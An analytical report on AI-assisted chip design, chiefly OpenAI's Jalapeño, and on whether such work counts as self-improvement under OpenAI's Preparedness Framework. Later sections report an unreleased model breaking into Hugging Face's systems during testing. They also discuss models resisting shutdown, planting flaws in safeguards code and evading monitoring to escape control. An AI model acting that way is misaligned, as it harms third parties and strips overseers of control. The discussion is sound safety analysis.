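Itoh and Kadomoto also counted how much the person and the models each did, which OpenAI and AMD have not done for their project. The person decided what kind of processor to build, set the goals, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. In part of the project, a GPT model or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 assigned and reviewed tasks, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote and analysed the RTL. The incomplete records for three of the changes in the final core contain 11 messages from the person to the coordinating model. That model issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews, and the agents tried 29 candidate designs and ran 115 simulations. The models did nearly all of the detailed engineering on those changes.

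Some developers have removed people from the steps between specification and layout. Kundu reported in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that an agent from the startup Verkor went from a specification to a finished layout file for a core called VerCore in 12 hours. But Verkor found that people had to write the specification very precisely, with requirements the agent could measure. When the specification set no target for cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much more slowly. An experienced engineer would probably have known this was unacceptable without being told.

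OpenAI's next step is GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model it announced with Synopsys on 30 September 2026. In *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, Uko (2026) described the aim as letting engineers deliver more sophisticated chips faster, so engineers still have a role. According to 雷峰网, the model is meant to read the design tools' reports on timing, verification and area, then propose the next version of the circuit itself.

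General models can already fix timing problems in simpler designs. In the Tokyo project, one change made a signal arrive 0.291 nanoseconds too late for a clock that ticks every 7.7 nanoseconds. The coordinating model used the timing report to request a design that gave the new data its own small memory, and the final core met its deadline with 0.003 nanoseconds to spare. A flagship GPU is much harder because it has vastly more signal paths, and each must be on time across a range of temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variations. Chip companies also keep their designs and tool reports secret, so a general model has probably seen few examples from advanced chips. Training with Synopsys could help most here.

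With access to these tools, OpenAI could also replace Yosys's rough estimates with a circuit's timing and area after layout. But layout runs are too slow for thousands of versions, so a model will still have to choose most of its candidates using faster, less accurate tests, much as the agents in Tokyo did.

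## How much do better chips speed up AI research, and how soon?

A better circuit cannot speed up AI research until it is manufactured and installed in a data centre. For Jalapeño, OpenAI and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis have published enough dates to trace almost all of one cycle of the hardware loop.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring a chip team |
| Early 2025 | A model, GPT-4o or o3-mini, starts improving circuits |
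| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Bring-up of the first chips begins |
| June 2026 | Samples run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark in the lab |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes performance results |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment |
| 2027 | Production grows, with most of the output late in the year |

The tape-out and production dates come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs. They wrote in late August that the team had worked with real silicon for only three months, so bring-up began around May. On this timeline, the circuits that a model improved in early 2025 will take nearly two years to reach a data centre, and nearly three to get there in large numbers.

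OpenAI replaced its models several times in that period. In August 2024 it reported that GPT-4o could solve 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. GPT-5 solved 75% a year later, three months before Jalapeño's tape-out. By November 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on designing whole processor cores.

These cycles overlap, however. OpenAI said in August that a second generation of the chip was deep in development and a third was taking shape, so newer models can work on those designs while the first chip is still in production. A revised version of the first chip was already at the factory. Shan and colleagues put its gain in performance per watt at about 25%, but they don't say how much of that came from AI.

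### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out", while Shan and colleagues say about 16. Both counts end in November 2025. OpenAI's starts in February 2025, about when it began using its models in the work. Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring for the team, around July 2024. Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, also gives 16 months and says work started from scratch in mid-2024.

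The two figures are compatible if OpenAI leaves out about seven months of hiring and early planning. But a comparison with another company's chip is fair only if both counts start at the same point. At the top of its June announcement, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the chip went "from design to production in nine months". That is wrong whichever starting point is used, because the company still had only engineering samples in August 2026.

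Nobody has reported how long the same team would have needed without the models. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's heavy spending, its pragmatic choices and the quality of its engineers. OpenAI mentions Broadcom's expertise and says the models accelerated "parts of" the process.

Even a large speed-up in design would shorten the loop only moderately. The loop runs 22 months, from February 2025 to the planned deployment in December 2026, and 13 of those months come after tape-out. If AI halved the nine months of design, the loop would still take about 17 and a half months.

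### What OpenAI measured in August

OpenAI tested Jalapeño with InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for serving AI models. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The tests used three models with downloadable weights and compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 systems.

| Model | Compared with | Tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Shortest time for a full answer, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
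|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 s and 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 s and 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 s and 5.31 s |

These numbers are the basis for OpenAI's headline claim of 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt at peak throughput and 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency. The two advantages don't occur together, because a chip gets the most work done when it handles many requests at once and responds fastest when it handles few.

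OpenAI calculated work per watt from the chips' power ratings, which are 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying work per watt by these ratings gives the throughput of a single chip. By that measure, Jalapeño processes about 11% more tokens than a GB200 on GPT-OSS, but 17% fewer than a GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and 23% fewer on Kimi K2.5. Its advantage in peak throughput per watt therefore comes mostly from its low power needs. That suits OpenAI, which Shan and colleagues say is short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space.

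OpenAI supplied all the efficiency figures. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in the lab and confirmed that the chip answered a set of maths problems as well as Nvidia's chips did. But nobody ran the analysts' preferred test, which imitates agents with long histories and many turns. Peddie's claim that the figures hold up under independent testing is therefore too generous.

They also consider Blackwell the wrong chip to compare with Jalapeño, which uses HBM4, a newer type of memory that Nvidia introduced with its next generation, Rubin. Compared with Rubin's best published results from July, Jalapeño still produced more output tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. It did this without speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them. The Rubin results used it, so Jalapeño may have room to improve.

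Most of Jalapeño's advantage can't come from the circuits that AI rewrote. The models cut standard-cell area by an estimated 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. Even if the whole chip were made of such logic and shrank by 13%, the same silicon would hold only 1/0.87 = 1.15 times as many circuits, far short of 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt. The actual contribution must be smaller, since much of the chip does other things. In August OpenAI also reported a smaller area saving of 8% for the vector unit, possibly because it counted the whole unit rather than only its standard cells.

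Other features explain more of the result. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes a chip divided into 64 slices, each with its own share of the memory, so data travels shorter and more predictable distances. OpenAI also designed the network, software and racks around language models. AI may have helped with some of these choices, but the companies have published no figures on its contribution.

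### What an inference chip can speed up

An AI agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and then decides what to do next, so delays at each step add up over a long task. In the fastest setting on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced 700 tokens per second for one user, against 169 on the GB300. At those speeds, an agent would need about 5 minutes to write 200,000 tokens on Jalapeño, compared with about 20 minutes on the GB300.

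The benefit shrinks if the agent spends most of its time waiting for something else. If the same agent also has to wait an hour for a training experiment on other chips, the whole task takes about 65 minutes instead of 80. Jalapeño would help most with research that is mostly writing and reasoning, and least with research that depends on long experiments.

Reinforcement learning falls in between, because only the stage where the model generates attempts is inference. If that stage takes 80% of the time and becomes 1.7 times faster, a run takes 0.8/1.7 + 0.2 = 0.67 of the original time, making it about 1.5 times as fast. The 80% is an assumption, and the real share varies with the task. Shan and colleagues report that people at OpenAI are interested in how to make coherent use of a million attempts, and cheap inference would make such experiments more affordable.

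Jalapeño is poorly suited to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Each training step changes billions of numbers by tiny amounts, and Jalapeño is fastest with numbers of only four bits. Its four-bit format can express just eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), multiplied by a scale that a block of numbers shares. A 1% increase to a number stored as 3 would be lost in rounding. Tom's Hardware notes that the format may not be enough for training, and Jalapeño's peak speed with eight-bit numbers is only about a quarter of its four-bit peak. In 2025, however, Nvidia's researchers pretrained a 12-billion-parameter model largely in a four-bit format by keeping the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. But OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for pretraining, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* says the company still depends heavily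 on Nvidia and others for training.

Jalapeño could help pretraining indirectly by taking over inference from GPUs. A company with 100 megawatts of GPUs might use 60 for inference and 40 for training. If it replaced the inference GPUs with chips that do 1.7 times the work per watt, inference would need about 35 megawatts. The other 25 could go to training, increasing the power available for it by more than 60%.

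OpenAI may prefer to use the savings to serve its customers. In June, Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that the company planned to use the chips for customer queries. How much of the gain reaches research depends on how OpenAI divides its computing power, and it doesn't publish that division.

### How many days of growth is a better circuit worth?

OpenAI has not published the size of the matrix unit, but suppose it fills 30% of the chip. Making the unit 10% smaller would then free 3% of the chip. If the designers make the chip 3% smaller, each silicon wafer yields roughly 3% more chips.

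They could instead fill the freed space with more matrix circuits. The old circuits now need 27% of the original area, so 30% of that area can hold 30/27 = 1.11 times as many. This raises the chip's peak arithmetic speed by 11%, but only some of its work benefits because the chip often waits for memory. If arithmetic limits the chip half the time, the chip becomes about 5% faster overall.

AI computing power is growing so fast that gains of this size correspond to days or weeks. If it grows by a factor g each year, a gain by a factor k is worth

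days of growth = 365 × ln(k) / ln(g)

A common value for g is 4.5, roughly the factor by which the computing power used in the largest training runs grows each year. The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year, according to an early 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI. The slower rate is the better value for a chip that will mostly run inference.

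| Gain in computing power | At 4.5-fold growth | At 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (smaller matrix unit, smaller chip) | 7 days | 9 days |
| 5% (smaller matrix unit, more arithmetic) | 12 days | 15 days |
| 14% (AMD's best block result, applied to a whole chip) | 32 days | 40 days |
| 50% (Jalapeño's smallest gain in work per watt) | 98 days | 124 days |
| 90% (Jalapeño's largest) | 156 days | 196 days |

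The 14% row is deliberately too favourable, because it treats AMD's best block as if it were the whole chip. Even so, it would deliver a given amount of computing power only about a month sooner. The last two rows assume that a company short of power moves all its work to Jalapeño, but it can't move training there.

These are one-off gains. A company that gets 14% more from its chips is about a month ahead of where it would have been, and stays a month ahead unless further improvements follow. Part of the growth in the table already comes from better chips, so such a gain may sustain that growth rather than add to it.

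AI research speeds up by less than computing power does, because people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, then 14% more compute raises the pace by about 7%, and a year's research covers what would otherwise have taken 390 days. The true relation is uncertain, and it could be stronger if AI agents took over more of the work. This estimate doesn't address whether such small gains would compound over many rounds of improvement.

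### Faster kernels need no factory

OpenAI's models produced larger gains on Jalapeño by writing software for it. Using GPT-Astra and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team took less than two months to get good performance from three models it hadn't originally planned to support. AI-written kernels for selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the existing versions by human experts. Those parts were attention blocks and mixture-of-experts blocks, the latter of which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks.

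The whole model speeds up by less than the selected blocks do. If those blocks take 60% of the running time and become 1.65 times as fast, the model runs about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison may also make the AI look better than it is, because Jalapeño was new and the experts had spent only a few months with real chips. Engineers have worked on kernels for Nvidia's GPUs for years, so there is probably less room to improve them.

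Still, this work is fast compared with the two years that a circuit takes. Shan and colleagues saw throughput at some settings more than double in less than two weeks. When OpenAI decided to benchmark DeepSeek R1, it had no kernels for that model's unusual form of attention, and Codex wrote efficient ones without help from the company's kernel engineers. Early kernel work on the chip had needed more help from people. A simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5% lets the team test code before running it on hardware.

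Jalapeño's designers partly relied on a model's ability to write good kernels. The chip depends on fetching data from memory at the right moment, which is hard for people to plan, and Shan and colleagues think OpenAI left the tedious search for good timings to Codex. Such a model therefore makes it practical to build chips that people would find awkward to program.

Google had combined the two routes earlier. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Those figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is worth two or three days of growth by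 the formula above, but Google could use it immediately to train the same family of models that had found it.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5% and found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In December 2025, Google began offering AlphaEvolve to cloud customers, so other companies could try it on their own code.

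AlphaEvolve's chip result was much more modest. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's TPUs, and the chip's designers accepted the change for a coming version. Google gave no percentage for the saving and acknowledged that its synthesis tools had independently found the same improvement. OpenAI's one-cycle multiplier is more impressive circuit design, because synthesis software generally can't change how many cycles a calculation takes.

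OpenAI notes that each new model family needs new kernels, whereas a smaller multiplier circuit on the chip helps every model that uses it. A kernel also can't exceed the chip's peak speed, so once it reaches 90% of that peak, the best possible rewrite adds only another 11%. Further progress then needs a better chip or an algorithm that requires less computation. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that AI progress compounds fastest when chips, software and models improve together.

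### Wafers, memory and megawatts

The next target for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts of installed chips. Shan and colleagues describe a two-rack unit that holds 128 chips and draws roughly 160 kilowatts. If cooling is ignored, 100 megawatts would power about 625 units, or about 80,000 chips.

The first 100 megawatts of Jalapeño chips are a small part of OpenAI's computing power. Friar said in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.2 in 2023. If Jalapeño does 1.7 times as much work per watt as Blackwell, those 100 megawatts do the work of 170 megawatts of Blackwell chips. The extra 70 megawatts equal less than 4% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, and a smaller share of what it has now.

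Each of the 80,000 chips needs one of the largest pieces of silicon a factory can print, made with one of TSMC's most advanced processes. Rubin's main dies are similar in size and use the same process, so the two chips compete for the same kind of production capacity. Smaller circuits help a little by putting more computation on each wafer, but they don't increase the number of wafers a factory can make.

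Memory is a separate constraint. Each Jalapeño carries 216 gigabytes of HBM4, so 80,000 of them need about 17 million gigabytes, and Nvidia and AMD are buying HBM4 too. An AI-designed adder doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold a model, and it does little to speed up the stage of inference in which the chip mostly waits for data.

A chip that does more per watt gets more computing out of a data centre's power connection, but the data centre still needs that connection. Shan and colleagues report that grid connections repeatedly take longer to get than the hardware and buildings, which is why some operators install gas turbines on site. Cooling and backup power also limit a site. Peddie expects hardware supply and data centre operations, rather than chip design, to hold Jalapeño back from now on.

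## What does the Preparedness Framework say about AI self-improvement?

OpenAI defines AI self-improvement as the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. The definition comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025. Version 2 still appears to be current in December 2026, although OpenAI said in August that it would revise it.

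OpenAI is revising the framework because Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and because an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new framework will combine monitoring, security and alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), and will apply them throughout training as well as at release. OpenAI did not mention the self-improvement thresholds in that statement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dates from 2023, but these thresholds must be newer, because they use as an example the models o1 and o3, which OpenAI announced in 2024.

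OpenAI kept using version 2 after August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared Astra the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, using version 2's wording of the threshold. OpenAI's safety report of 17 November for its latest models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), still has the same three Tracked Categories and High and Critical levels. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

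### Which risks OpenAI tracks

Under the framework, severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies. It makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path by which frontier AI would cause severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
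- Severe: a plausible scenario ends in harm on the scale just described.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Self-improvement fits these criteria less obviously than a biological weapon does, because faster research doesn't injure anyone by itself. OpenAI tracks it because AI capabilities could accelerate rapidly, in a way that is hard to monitor and with severe consequences that are hard to predict. The company calls this risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable.

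Measurability is the hardest of the five criteria to satisfy. OpenAI can test how well a model writes training code or reproduces a published result, but several uncertain steps lie between a good score and thousands of deaths. The path is shorter in biology, because the tests cover the stages of making a weapon. OpenAI also describes the acceleration as "hard-to-track", which is hard to reconcile with a criterion that requires close tracking.

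### From Model Autonomy to a category of its own

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, a beta, on 18 December 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI said that this was well before its models approached such capabilities, and that it had wanted a guide for recognising progress and planning its response.

The first version had no separate category for self-improvement. Research ability was one part of Model Autonomy, alongside a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. One way for a model to reach the Critical level was to do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a method that doubled computing efficiency.

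In version 2, OpenAI split the Model Autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category. The other two became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers models that copy themselves, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI explained that self-improvement poses a distinct risk and needs different tests, and that its threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough.

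The division makes sense because a model could make researchers much faster while they direct every step, or work alone for weeks without being any good at research. It also changed what OpenAI measures. The 2023 example was a single discovery, but the numerical and staffing comparisons in version 2 both concern the overall pace of research.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had not affected how it carried out the policy. The first model OpenAI launched under version 2 was o3.

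### High: an engineer for every researcher

A model reaches High when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A research engineer writes and debugs training code, sets up experiments and keeps large runs going, while the researcher decides what to study. In a lab with 500 researchers, a model at this level would have the same effect as hiring 500 good engineers, though it would not supply the extra computers those engineers might want for their experiments.

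The fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as people get used to better tools. OpenAI's researchers now work with coding agents. If the company compared each new model with the previous one, every step might look small even after the models had transformed the work. The baseline for biology is also fixed, at 2021.

The threshold also refers to every researcher, so a model that greatly helps one team, such as the chip designers, doesn't meet it for that reason alone. It would have to help researchers across the staff, or help some of them so much that the total effect was as large.

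OpenAI treats High mainly as a warning that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is at High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol is below it.

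### Critical: a generation in four weeks

A model reaches Critical when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates here with fully automated AI research and development. That is narrower than the usual meaning, in which AI only has to help build better AI. OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which is enough:

- Leading indicator: the model is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
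- Lagging indicator: the model causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at the Critical pace. The Critical pace is five times the 2024 pace, so the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. That works out to 2.6 such steps a year at the 2024 pace and 13 at the Critical pace.

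The lagging indicator can confirm the acceleration only after a good deal of it has happened. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would by then have gone through about four generations of models, which would have taken 80 weeks at the 2024 pace. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the framework how it would recognise a superhuman research scientist. The company is also trying to build something close to one, since the goals it listed in September include an automated AI researcher.

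The two thresholds are far apart. A model that made OpenAI's research three times as fast as in 2024 would cut the time for a model generation from 20 weeks to about seven. It would still be rated High, however long that pace lasted, unless it also counted as a superhuman scientist.

The model must also cause the speed-up. OpenAI has far more computing power than it had in 2024, which makes research faster whether or not the models help. To apply the lagging indicator, the company would have to separate the models' effect from that of the added computing power.

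### How research could outrun oversight

OpenAI warns that at the Critical level, new capabilities could bring new risks too quickly for the company's current oversight to find and reduce them. It includes losing human control of the AI system itself among those risks.

Suppose testing a new model and fixing the problems found takes six weeks. If a generation takes 20 weeks, the safety team finishes 14 weeks before the next model arrives. But if generations shorten to four weeks, the team falls further behind with each one, and OpenAI would have to cut the testing short, slow down the research or find a faster way to test.

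AI might also speed up testing. OpenAI wrote in August that it expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that its safeguards can grow with the models' capability. If AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up other research, six weeks of testing could shrink to little more than one, and the backlog would never form. But some checks are hard to speed up, such as watching a model's behaviour over months of use. People would also have to trust the models that do the checking, which may share the flaws of the models they check.

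### What each threshold requires

The safeguards OpenAI lists at High differ between the three categories.

| Safeguard at High | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against misuse by outside users | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Protection against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

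A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Security controls instead protect the model and OpenAI's systems from intruders and from insiders who abuse their access. They include encryption, strict limits on who can access the model, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits.

OpenAI doesn't explain why security is enough for self-improvement at this level. A likely reason is that selling access to a good research assistant causes no severe harm by itself, but a thief who copied the model could use it to speed up research at a laboratory with no safeguards.

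This reasoning leaves out what the model might do inside OpenAI. A model that works as an engineer for every researcher would write much of the code that trains and tests its successors. If it were misaligned, it could plant flaws in that code. OpenAI addresses this possibility elsewhere in the framework, in a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards, which covers models that embed vulnerabilities in safeguards code.

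*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, welcomes the attention to misaligned models in internal use but points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against them. That is right for the Tracked Categories, but OpenAI also lists "potential" responses for the Research Categories that could close part of the gap. If a model is capable of Long-range Autonomy and has reached High in any Tracked Category, including self-improvement, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's safety advisers could also ask for more than security controls under the general rule that any system at High must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk before it is deployed.

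The gap makes little practical difference for GPT-6.2 Astra because the model is also at Critical in cybersecurity, where the requirements are stricter. The gap would matter for a model that was excellent at research but only modestly skilled at hacking.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, so the length of a halt would depend on how quickly OpenAI could write one and what it decided was sufficient.

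OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another company develops or releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI could be tempted to do this for self-improvement, because a company that automates its research first may pull further ahead every month.

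### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that the company uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Self-improvement would probably begin with these agents, since OpenAI's researchers can use a model long before customers do.

Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Testers are supposed to bring out the model's full ability by using the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses, and OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group weighs all the evidence, so a score above the preset level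 doesn't necessarily mean the model has crossed the threshold. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation, for instance by outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second document, the Safeguards Report, and recommends whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can reject its advice. It can also decide without consulting the group, which OpenAI says can't "filibuster".

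Only OpenAI's board of directors can overrule the leadership, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course of action. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Outside experts may give opinions and test models, but under the framework they can't block a decision. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it considers them necessary, so outsiders can criticise a decision after the fact.

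All of this depends on the staff who build and run the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### A second framework for regulators

OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework voluntarily. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It is the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and a public summary of the one OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, the company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

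The legal document has a much lower bar for harm, which includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

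OpenAI lists self-improvement there as one possible cause of loss of control, together with deception and misalignment, rather than as its own category. It sorts models into three tiers. For cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds. The tiers for loss of control describe how well a model performs compared with human experts, how long it can work alone and how well it can evade monitoring, but they don't mention the pace of research.

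The two documents could therefore lead to different ratings for the same model. If a model made AI research five times as fast for several months but never hid anything from its overseers, it would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework. But it would not fit the top tier for loss of control, because OpenAI's description of that tier includes a model stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out an escape from human control.

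## Does designing AI chips count as self-improvement under the framework?

The Preparedness Framework doesn't mention chips or computing power in its definition of AI self-improvement or in its thresholds for that category. Whether designing AI chips counts therefore depends on how one interprets the wording, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might interpret it differently from an outside reader.

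### Does a faster chip "accelerate AI research"?

OpenAI's definition is based on a model's ability "to accelerate AI research". This could include anything a model does that makes AI research faster, such as designing a better chip. Under a narrower reading, the model has to speed up work on AI models themselves, either by doing some of it or by helping the people who do.

The best support for the broad reading, under which chip design counts as self-improvement, is that OpenAI's definition doesn't limit how a system accelerates AI research. The definition lists increasing the system's own capability after the word "including", which makes it one case among others. The rapid acceleration that worries OpenAI would also be just as hard to control if it came from better chips.

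AI research also depends directly on computing power. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, and when it released o3, it said it had increased the training compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold. Researchers now also use a lot of inference. According to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents by mid-August 2026. If new chips made inference 1.5 times as efficient and the savings reached the researchers, $600 would buy what now costs $900.

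The thresholds support the narrow reading because they compare models with research engineers and research scientists, whose jobs don't normally involve designing circuits. OpenAI also defined the biological category by "research, development, and skill-building" but the self-improvement category by research alone, which might mean that it left out development on purpose. That second argument is weak, though, because OpenAI uses "AI R&D" in the self-improvement category's Critical threshold.

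OpenAI's later publications also support the narrow reading. In September, OpenAI mentioned the "self-improvement loop" in the same sentence as its plan for an automated AI researcher. On 18 November, the day it published the chip report, OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines what coding agents' effect on research indicates about recursive self-improvement. It has sections on how much researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run, but none on chips. OpenAI's website lists that report under both research and safety, and the chip report only under research. These labels suggest that OpenAI saw the chip work as an application of its models and the coding agents as a possible step towards self-improvement, though they aren't a safety ruling.

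The broad reading counts every cause of faster research, which would include a model that attracts paying customers, because their money buys more chips. Its defenders can reply that the thresholds screen out small and remote effects, so the definition doesn't have to. The narrow reading separates a faster attention kernel from a faster attention circuit, even though both do the same job for a researcher and someone who writes kernels at an AI company could easily have the title of research engineer. The broad reading fits the definition better, but the narrow one is closer to how OpenAI has used the idea since.

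### Which model would get the credit?

The broad reading has a practical problem with timing. OpenAI assesses a model before deploying it, but the circuits that a model began improving for Jalapeño in early 2025 are not due in data centres until the end of 2026. If the hardware gain counts as the impact of the model that produced it, that impact begins almost two years after the assessment, when OpenAI's researchers have moved on to other models.

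OpenAI could forecast the effect instead. The framework defines self-improvement as an ability, so a model might qualify before anyone has manufactured the circuits it designs. But the High threshold and the lagging indicator for Critical both describe effects on the pace of research, and the framework includes no method for estimating an effect that depends on manufacturing the chips first.

OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model fine-tuned from one below High, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. That exemption doesn't apply to GPT-Synopsys, the specialised chip-design model, if OpenAI builds it on a model already at High. The need for a new assessment would then depend on whether the existing Safeguards Report still covers the risks. Much better chip design would be a reason to reassess the model only if OpenAI regarded it as part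 of a Tracked Category.

### High: are chip engineers OpenAI researchers?

To reach the High threshold, a model must have the same impact as giving "every OpenAI researcher" a good research engineer assistant. AMD's engineers don't work for OpenAI, so speeding up their work doesn't count directly. On the broad reading, it could count later if the improved GPUs speed up research at OpenAI.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's own chip engineers count as researchers. The framework doesn't define "researcher", but elsewhere OpenAI treats the two as separate groups. In November it wrote that "OpenAI engineers" had used the models to develop Jalapeño. When OpenAI unveiled the chip in June, its hardware head, Richard Ho, credited close collaboration with the company's researchers, which implies that he didn't count his own team among them.

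The work could still be evidence of how much a model would help researchers. OpenAI says the AMD project made a year's design progress in less than five months, a speed-up of more than 2.4 times. A second engineer of equal skill usually at most doubles what one engineer gets done, and often adds less because the two have to coordinate. If OpenAI's figure is right, the model therefore helped each engineer more than one good assistant would have.

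There are reasons not to take the AMD comparison at face value. The companies haven't explained how they estimated a normal year's progress, which might be only a few percent for a circuit that AMD had already refined for years. OpenAI's baseline for High is also different, since it is what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024, not the usual pace of another company's chip engineers.

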